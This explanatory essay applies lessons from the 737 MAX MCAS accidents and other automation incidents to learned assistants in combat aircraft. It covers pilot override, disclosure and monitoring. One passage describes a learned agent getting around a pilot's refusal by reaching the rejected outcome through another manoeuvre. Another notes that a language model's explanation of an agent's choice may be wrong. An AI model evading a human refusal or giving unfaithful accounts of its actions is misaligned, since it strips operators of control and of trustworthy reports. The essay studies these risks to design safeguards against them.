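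Before a weapon is released, an assistant might detect that the target is sending a friendly identification signal. Briefly holding the weapon and asking the pilot to confirm could prevent an attack on friendly forces, but a permanent block could leave the pilot defenceless against an enemy that had copied the signal. A soft limit therefore seems right. The assistant would show the reason for the hold, and the pilot could fire with a second deliberate press. Even that delay may be too long for a pilot under attack, so designers would need to test it in defensive situations as well as in planned strikes.

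### Hostile data and necessary risks

Sensors fail because of weather, wear and poor maintenance, and in war an enemy also tries to make them fail at the worst moment. The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate in the example doesn't account for enemy deception. If deception raises the rate to 5 percent, the assistant produces about 50,000 false alarms for its 99 correct interventions, so only 0.2 percent of its interventions are correct. It should then hold back even when a wrong intervention does one hundredth as much harm as a missed one.

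More sensors won't help much if the same deception affects them all. Two satellite-navigation receivers can give the same false position, much as two frozen vanes gave matching false readings on the Lufthansa flight. Inertial navigation, which measures the aircraft's own motion, is a more independent check. Designers still can't predict every trick, so limiting what an intervention can do is more dependable than assuming the data will be good.

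Pilots may also have to accept risks that would be foolish in training. A pilot might fly very low to hide from a radar, overstress the aircraft to avoid a missile or continue an attack with a damaged engine. The assistant could measure the danger correctly and still be wrong to intervene because it undervalued the mission.

The two rows of losses in the threshold table could describe the same intervention on different days. An unnecessary pull-up might carry a loss of 1 on a training flight and 20 over enemy air defences, where climbing exposes the aircraft. Even with identical sensors, the assistant should act on the training flight but hold back over the air defences.

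This is a good reason to let pilots or commanders set the assistant's authority for each mission, as F/A-18 pilots can raise their load limit with a switch. Letting the assistant adjust its authority based on its own assessment of the battle would be much riskier, because false data could then change both its estimate of the danger and its permission to act.

### What MCAS can teach about AI

In both 737 MAX accidents, the pilots overrode MCAS for a time but did not regain lasting control. The Lion Air captain countered it with his trim switches for about five minutes, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew's cutout switches completely blocked its third command. Some papers that draw lessons for AI from the accidents misdescribe this. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that the pilots of both flights were "unable to override the system before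 impact", which is wrong if taken literally.

Giving the pilot an override is not enough. MCAS had one, but it stopped one command and then allowed the next. An AI assistant with a prominent disengage button could have the same fault.

Barkett and colleagues' main argument, which doesn't depend on that sentence, is about the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a breach of safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. They attribute it to production pressure, false assurance from past success, poor flow of safety information and weakening independent oversight. Boeing fits much of this, since its finding about slow pilot responses apparently never reached the FAA.

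The MAX accidents are a weaker example of false assurance from past success. NASA had seen seals erode on earlier Space Shuttle flights before *Challenger* broke apart, but airlines had flown the MAX for less than a year and a half before the first crash, and Boeing had no long series of harmless MCAS failures to reassure it. Oversight is a stronger parallel, because the company that builds a combat agent may also define the tests the agent has to pass.

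Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, goes further and writes that MCAS could activate repeatedly "without human override". Tallam also writes that manual overrides took excessive force. That is fair for the column and the hand wheel once the aircraft was far out of trim, but not for the trim switches, which pilots work with a thumb.

MCAS was fixed logic, not a trained system, as Tallam acknowledges, and it did what its rules required when given a false reading. Tallam still treats it as an AI-driven system and its failure as goal misgeneralization, in which a learned system pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. Tallam also counts the lack of adaptive learning among MCAS's faults, but Boeing fixed MCAS with better fixed rules, and software that changed its behaviour in flight would have been even harder for a crew to understand.

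An earlier analysis, Bergstra and Burgess's *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2019), is more useful for designers. They suggest treating the accidents as a case of feature interaction, in which functions that make sense separately cause trouble together. They list what each part of a system offers and what the other parts accept. Two vanes offered data but MCAS accepted data from only one, and they say a simple count would have revealed this mismatch. They also note that pulling the column countered runaway trim on the previous 737 but not on the MAX. They describe the cutout switches as the only remaining solution, which overlooks the trim switches.

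Feature interaction could be worse on a fighter with an envelope limiter, Auto GCAS and a learned assistant. Suppose the assistant turns left to avoid a missile while the pilot pulls right, and the limiter restricts the combined command. The aircraft may then fly close to the ground on a path that neither the pilot nor the assistant commanded. Testing each function separately wouldn't reveal this problem.

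A learned agent is harder to prove safe than MCAS, which limits the analogy between them. Engineers could read MCAS's rules, reproduce its failure and calculate that the new version can't move the stabilizer more than 2.5 degrees in one event. For a learned agent, they have to rely much more on trials. Showing with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 situations without a false alarm. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's intercepts were flawless, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 10.

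Simulation can supply a large number of test flights. According to AIN, Saab's new computing facility can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the period its older computers needed for 1,200. But these tests can't reveal a failure that the simulator leaves out. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but omitted the false stall warning that came with it in both accidents. Evidence about one version of an agent also may not hold for a version that replaces it a few days later.

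A learned agent could also get around a refusal in a way that MCAS couldn't. MCAS repeated the same command, so a rule against repetition was easy to write. If the pilot refuses a learned agent's left turn, the agent might try a climb or a change of speed that leads to the same result. Designers would have to write a rule against the outcome the pilot rejected and enforce it in fixed software outside the agent.

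## What pilots must be told about automation that can oppose them

A pilot can refuse an automatic action only after recognising that it is automatic. The Lion Air pilots had little chance of recognising MCAS, because Boeing had obtained the FAA's permission to leave it out of their manual.

### How MCAS left the manual

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 generation to move to the MAX with only what the FAA calls Level B training, which they can complete on a computer instead of in a simulator. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours of this training, and the FAA later estimated that the approved course took about two hours.

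Boeing had a financial stake in this aim. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly both generations of the 737 interchangeably. In July 2014 Boeing promised in a press release that pilots wouldn't need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision.

Airlines had good reason to want this. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. Giving each pair of pilots one two-hour session would have taken 210 days, with the simulator running 20 hours a day.

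The committee found that the aim also counted against design features that might have required new training, such as a synthetic airspeed indicator. This instrument calculates airspeed from other measurements as a check on the normal reading.

Boeing mocked up a separate warning light for MCAS in 2012 but decided to use the existing speed trim failure light instead. An internal email from 2014 on how to show an MCAS failure reads "With annunciation, failure is minor" and "Without annunciation, failure is major". A separate light would have come on when MCAS failed to act, so it wouldn't have identified the false activations in the accidents, but it would have shown every MAX pilot that MCAS existed.

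Some people at Southwest did know about MCAS. In July 2014 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, and a colleague gave the airline a 75-page presentation with two slides on the system. The slides described an earlier, weaker version that would trim the nose down by itself near a stall.

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the flight crew operations manual. He called it "completely transparent to the flight crew" and wrote that it operated only far outside the normal envelope. The FAA agreed. In January 2017 he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the list of differences between the two 737 generations.

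The committee couldn't establish whether anyone had told Forkner about the redesign. His description fitted the original version fairly well but not the new one. If a single false reading can trigger a function, pilots may encounter it anywhere in the flight envelope, not just in the region it was designed for.

### An alert that needed an optional display

The MAX was also supposed to show pilots the message AOA DISAGREE when the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Lion Air's faulty vane was off by 21 degrees, but the message could not appear on that aircraft.

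In 2015 Boeing's supplier, Rockwell Collins, fixed a different display fault and in doing so made the message depend on an optional angle-of-attack dial. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing this dependence. Fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air accident had the dial, and the message didn't work on the rest.

Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

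Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the message critical to safety. That's defensible if the question is whether a crew can fly without it. But a manual that promises a message that can't appear is worse than one that never mentions it. Suppose a pilot sees conflicting airspeeds and thinks a bad vane is as likely as some other fault. The manual leads the pilot to expect the message in 99 percent of vane failures. If no message appears, the probability of a bad vane should fall to

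(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1%

A careful pilot would then look for the problem elsewhere, while one who had never heard of the message would keep an estimate of 50 percent, which is closer to the truth.

The message wouldn't have mentioned MCAS, so it's uncertain whether it would have helped the accident crews. It might have been more useful to maintenance staff. If the crew that landed safely in Jakarta had reported it, the staff would have had a reason to check the vane before the next flight.

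### What crews received between the accidents

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air accident, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The directive required crews to use a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure. Neither document named MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later, but in January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training material were still valid.

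The dispute over Ethiopian 302 was partly about whether this was enough. The NTSB (2023) said the Ethiopian finding on missing MCAS documentation was misleading because Boeing had given the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash.

That point is fair for operators but weaker for crews. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through software on its pilots' tablets. According to Aviation Week, the French investigators at BEA noted that this gave the airline no way to check that crews had read and understood them.

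The crew had probably absorbed the main instruction, since they found the cutout switches within 38 seconds, but they didn't trim the aircraft back before using them. Pilots are more likely to remember that step after a simulator session in which the hand wheel won't turn than after reading about it on a tablet, where it is easy to miss.

Knowledge isn't the only thing that helps a crew, though. The crew on the earlier flight to Jakarta knew less about MCAS than the Ethiopian crew did, but they landed safely. According to the House committee, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told them to cut power to the trim motor. He had no controls to hold and no checklist to read, so he could watch what the aircraft was doing.

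For the return to service, the FAA required a working AOA DISAGREE message on every MAX, eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more pilot training. Boeing had already reversed its position on simulator training in January 2020, recommending it for all MAX pilots.

### The disclosure law and the fraud case

The US certification law of December 2020 made part of this a legal duty. An airliner manufacturer must now tell the FAA the purpose, operation and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical flight control function or changes the flight path or airspeed. The flight manuals must describe how such a system works and what to do when it fails. The law also bars the manufacturer from offering buyers rebates tied to pilot training, as Boeing did with Southwest, until the FAA has set the training requirements for a new airliner.

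The law clearly covers MCAS, but it may not cover a function that only weakens the pilot's command, such as the damping that worked against the captain's flare over the Hudson. The law applies only to airliners, so it places no duty on the maker of a combat assistant.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the department would drop the charge after three years if the company complied. Prosecutors also tried Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The jury had to decide whether he had committed fraud, so its verdict doesn't show that pilots knew enough about MCAS.

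Relatives of the people killed contested the agreement, which the Justice Department had negotiated without consulting them. In October 2022 the court recognised more than a dozen of them as representatives of crime victims, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The relatives' lawyer, writing in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says the blowout exposed Boeing's failure to meet its obligations. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December.

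The department then chose not to prosecute. Boeing agreed in May 2025 to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He found that he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

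The relatives lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit found that the department had consulted them sufficiently this time and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case, as Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The dismissal stands, and no jury has heard the charge against Boeing. The department can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

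A false vane reading started both accident sequences, and the Ethiopian crew had some information about MCAS. The Fifth Circuit's summary of the facts therefore goes too far when it attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. Full disclosure would probably have improved both crews' chances, but it wouldn't have stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer.

### SAS 751 and the Hudson

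Long before MCAS, pilots encountered an automatic function they didn't know about. On 27 December 1991, Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) Flight 751, an MD-81, took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off at lift-off and damaged both rear-mounted engines. About 25 seconds later, the right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down.

Reducing thrust can stop a surge, and the captain pulled the throttle back a little. But the aircraft's Automatic Thrust Restoration, designed to add power if an engine failed during a reduced-thrust climb, increased power while he was trying to reduce it. Both engines failed less than 80 seconds into the flight. The captain landed the aircraft in a field, where it broke into three pieces, and all 129 people on board survived.

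Swedish investigators named the ice as the main cause and listed the thrust function and the pilots' lack of training in handling surges as contributing factors. Nobody at SAS knew the function existed, even though the manufacturer's manuals described it.

The information reached the airline but not this crew, so a law that only required manufacturers to disclose it would not have helped them. Someone also has to be responsible for getting it from the airline to its pilots, and for checking that this worked.

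The Airbus pilots in the Hudson ditching had been taught about alpha protection but not about its damping. In 2010 the NTSB recommended that Airbus operators expand ground school to cover the features of alpha protection "that can affect the pitch response of the airplane". Such details are easy to leave out because they seldom matter in routine flying. A pilot is most likely to need them at low speed and close to the ground, when there's no time to work them out.

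### Why crews lose track of automation

The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in airline cockpits through the 1990s. They used the term "mode awareness" for a pilot's knowledge of what the automation is doing and what it will do next. When that knowledge fails, the pilot experiences an "automation surprise", in which the aircraft does something unexpected or doesn't do something the pilot was counting on.

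They trace many surprises to mode changes that nobody in the cockpit commanded. The automation may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or speed, and the only sign may be a few letters changing on a display. Pilots may miss it because they have no reason to check the display for a change they didn't command.

A small misunderstanding of the automation can lead to a crash. In 1992, the crew of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had the autopilot in vertical-speed mode, where the same entry meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 900 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Both modes worked properly, and the display showed which one was active.

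In a full-mission simulator study published in 2000, Sarter and Woods found that experienced A320 pilots still made mode errors. They also saw more cases of pilots intervening late or not at all, and suggested the automation's greater independence as a possible reason.

Charles Billings, a NASA physician and researcher, had by then written a set of principles for cockpit automation. He argued that pilots must be in command, and that to command they must be involved and informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to be predictable. The original MCAS violated nearly all of these principles. A learned combat agent conflicts with them more fundamentally, because part of its value is that opponents can't predict it, and its own pilot may not be able to either.

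Christopher Hart, who chaired the international review of the MAX's certification, expects better reliability to make training harder. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (2019), he argues that it is hard to predict which failures to train for when systems are reliable, and that complex systems are hard for pilots to understand fully.

A rough calculation supports him. If a function misfires once in a million flight hours and a pilot flies 5,000 hours in a career, about 1 pilot in 200 will see it misfire. If the function were ten times more reliable, the figure would be 1 in 2,000. Nearly every pilot who encounters the failure will therefore be seeing it for the first time, unless they have seen it in a simulator.

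### When explanations make pilots check less

Pilots can also trust automation too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. One of its cases compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In 2003 Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The study attributes much of the difference between the two systems to how each service trained its operators and how much it expected them to question the machine.

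Experiments on whether it helps to explain the machine's reasoning have had mixed results. In a 2016 NASA study, Sadler and colleagues asked 12 airline-qualified pilots to act as ground dispatchers and divert several aircraft under time pressure. A planning program recommended airports in six scenarios. It showed basic data with each recommendation, and in some conditions also a risk rating, or the rating and the reasons for it. With more explanation, the pilots trusted the program more, agreed with it more often and checked its recommendations less.

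That is a good result if the recommendations are sound. A second experiment from 2016, by Mercado and colleagues, included bad ones. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent that proposed two plans for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. In three of every eight missions, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because the agent lacked some outside information. Participants performed better with fuller explanations, without a measurable increase in workload or response time.

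The difference may lie in what people could do with the explanation. Mercado's participants had information that the agent didn't, so seeing its reasoning could reveal what it had missed. If an assistant is right 90 times in 100, for example, an explanation that merely sounds convincing could do harm even while it raises the overall score.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions per 100 | Wrong advice accepted |
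|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 77 | 5 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 95% | 86 | 9.5 |

The pilot now makes more correct decisions but accepts nearly twice as much bad advice. If accepting bad advice causes ten times as much loss as refusing good advice, the total loss rises from 68 to about 100.

The two experiments support giving pilots facts they can check, such as which sensors detected a missile, rather than a general statement of confidence. But neither experiment put a pilot in a cockpit with an assistant moving the controls, so they don't show that pilots could use those facts during a two-second intervention.

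### What a combat pilot needs before flight

Pilots need an entry in the manual for every function that can add to their command, weaken it, delay it or replace it. This is broader than the 2020 law, and it would cover both the Hudson damping and an assistant that redirects a wingman. A useful entry can be short. For the original MCAS, it might have read:

With flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS applies up to 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim when one angle-of-attack vane reads high, even if the reading is false. Pulling the column doesn't stop it. The pilot must trim back fully with the thumb switches, then use the cutout switches within 5 seconds of releasing them, or MCAS starts again.

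That's fewer than 60 words, and it includes the step that might have saved Ethiopian 302. A combat assistant's functions have more conditions, so each needs about a page. The following entry, with illustrative values, is for an imaginary function that turns the aircraft away from a radar-guided missile.

| Missile evasion turn | Version 8 |
|---|---|
| When it can act | Only after you set EVADE to AUTO. It is off at engine start. |
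| Trigger | The missile-warning camera and the radar receiver both detect a missile, and the computed time to impact is under 6 seconds. |
| What it does | Makes a level turn away from the missile at up to 5 g for no more than 6 seconds, or about 65° of heading. |
| Total limit | Two turns in 5 minutes. It then stays off until you select it again. |
| What it can't do | It ignores heat-seeking missiles, which give the radar receiver nothing to detect. It can't see friendly aircraft that are off the data link. |
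| How you know it is acting | Two pulses in the stick, the spoken word "evading", and an arrow on the head-up display. |
| How to stop it | Press the paddle switch or push the stick against the turn. It won't turn again for the same missile unless a new source, such as a wingman's sensor, confirms it. |
| Signs of a false activation | The turn begins with no missile on the threat display. Stop it and set EVADE to OFF. |
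| Known false triggers | A wingman's flares combined with a friendly radar. Four false turns in 6,000 simulated attacks, none in 40 flight tests. |
| Signs of failure | EVADE FAIL and a single tone. An iced camera window gives no message, so run the self-test before you enter a threat area. |
| What you lose by switching it off | Nothing else. Manual flares, normal controls and ground-collision avoidance keep working. |
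| Changes since version 7 | Maximum load is now 5 g (was 4). It triggers at 6 seconds (was 5). |

The row on what the automation can't do may be the most valuable, because pilots learn from it when to expect no help. Without it, a pilot who has set EVADE to AUTO might notice that the aircraft hasn't turned and assume that no missile is coming. A MAX pilot who saw no AOA DISAGREE alert could have similarly assumed that the vanes agreed.

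The entry gives the simulated and flight-test results separately for a similar reason. Forty flights without a false turn are compatible with an actual rate of about 7 percent per flight, and a pilot who reads only "none in flight tests" would probably guess a much lower rate.

The list of changes is more important than its position suggests. Southwest learned about MCAS in 2014, but Boeing delivered a different version. An outdated description can be more dangerous than none if it leads pilots to believe a function is weaker than it is.

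The tablet instructions at Ethiopian Airlines suggest that reading the page isn't enough. Pilots should also experience a false activation of each function in a simulator, with all the other alerts that the same fault would produce. Practising 12 functions twice each, at three minutes a time, would take 72 minutes, which seems manageable. Designers would also learn from the results which functions pilots can't stop in time.

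Maintenance crews need the same entries, plus a list of the sensors each trigger depends on. Some of the people who worked on the air-data system of the B-2 that crashed at Guam thought its calibration affected only the altimeter.

### While the assistant is acting

The pilot has to know straight away that the assistant is moving the aircraft and how to make it stop. Pilots have to learn how to stop it in training, because there is little time to explain it in flight. People speak at roughly 2.5 words per second, so a two-second intervention leaves time for about five words. A ten-word explanation takes four seconds, during which a fighter at 250 metres per second travels a kilometre.

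So the signal should identify the function and leave the reasons for later. It must also differ from anything that happens in normal flight. The turning trim wheel on the MAX did not, because the older speed trim system moved it too. A pilot can feel a pulse in the stick while looking over a shoulder, though designers would have to test whether pilots notice it under high g.

The signal should come from simple software that monitors the commands going to the control surfaces. If the warning depended only on the assistant's own report of its actions, a fault in the assistant could disable the warning too. The monitoring software could compare the pilot's command with the one that reaches the surfaces and give the signal whenever the assistant's input accounts for a large difference.

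When the assistant can predict an intervention, it can show the pilot in advance. Auto GCAS does this with converging marks instead of words, which works because the computer can calculate how the danger will develop. A missile launch at close range has no such build-up, so for some functions the pilot's first sign of an intervention will be the aircraft turning.

The pilot also has to notice the signal among everything else in the cockpit. Another sound at the same volume would have done little to help the MAX crews. While an assistant is acting against the pilot, its signal should replace less urgent messages, and designers should test the signal together with those messages.

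### The record afterwards

Once the aircraft is safe, the display can show a short reason, such as "Turned left: missile, camera and radar. Stopped by pilot." That lets the pilot decide whether to leave the function on. If there was no missile, the pilot needs to know that before the function acts again.

The full record should be available on the ground and include the sensor values, the software version, the threshold that triggered the action, and both the assistant's and the pilot's commands. Storage isn't a serious obstacle, since recording 500 values 50 times a second, at 4 bytes each, takes 6 megabytes per minute.

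The aircraft should send this record to the maintenance staff without waiting for a pilot's report. The captain who landed safely in Jakarta left key details out of his report.

A record of a learned agent's inputs and outputs may not explain its choice. A language model could produce a fluent explanation of why the agent turned left, but the explanation might be wrong, and investigators would have trouble telling. The log should keep these explanations separate from the measured data. Engineers can rerun the same software on the recorded inputs, changing one at a time. If the agent no longer turns left when they remove the camera's detection, they have evidence, independent of the language model's explanation, that the detection contributed to the turn.

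### Learned behaviour, updates and secrecy

Nobody can list everything a learned agent might do, so its manual can't be complete in the way an MCAS manual could have been. The manual can still describe what the agent is unable to do. If fixed software outside the agent caps a turn at 5 g and 6 seconds, those limits hold even when the agent behaves in a way that no test has revealed. Pilots should learn these limits before they learn how the agent usually behaves.

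Frequent updates make an agent's habits harder to describe. Saab can change an agent on the Gripen within days, and a weekly update with a 20-minute briefing would take each pilot about 17 hours a year. Developers could shorten the briefings by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded situations. If the versions act differently in, say, 150 of them, the briefing can concentrate on the pattern in those cases, such as the new version breaking off attacks earlier. Any change to a trigger, a limit or the way to stop a function should require simulator practice before a pilot flies with it, even if this delays a tactical improvement.

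Secrecy matters because an enemy who knew that the evasion turn needs both a camera detection and a radar signal could try to fake them and drive the aircraft off its attack. But pilots need the same information to judge when to distrust the turn. Withholding it from them would repeat the MCAS problem, for a better reason but with the same effect on the pilot.

Most of what a pilot needs is less sensitive than the exact threshold. A pilot can recognise and stop a false turn without knowing whether it begins at 5 or 6 seconds. Foreign customers are a harder case, because a government may sell the aircraft without disclosing how its threat detection works. The seller should still tell the buyer's pilots about every opposing function, including its signal, its maximum movement and how to stop it. If the seller considers even that too secret, it can deliver the aircraft without the function.
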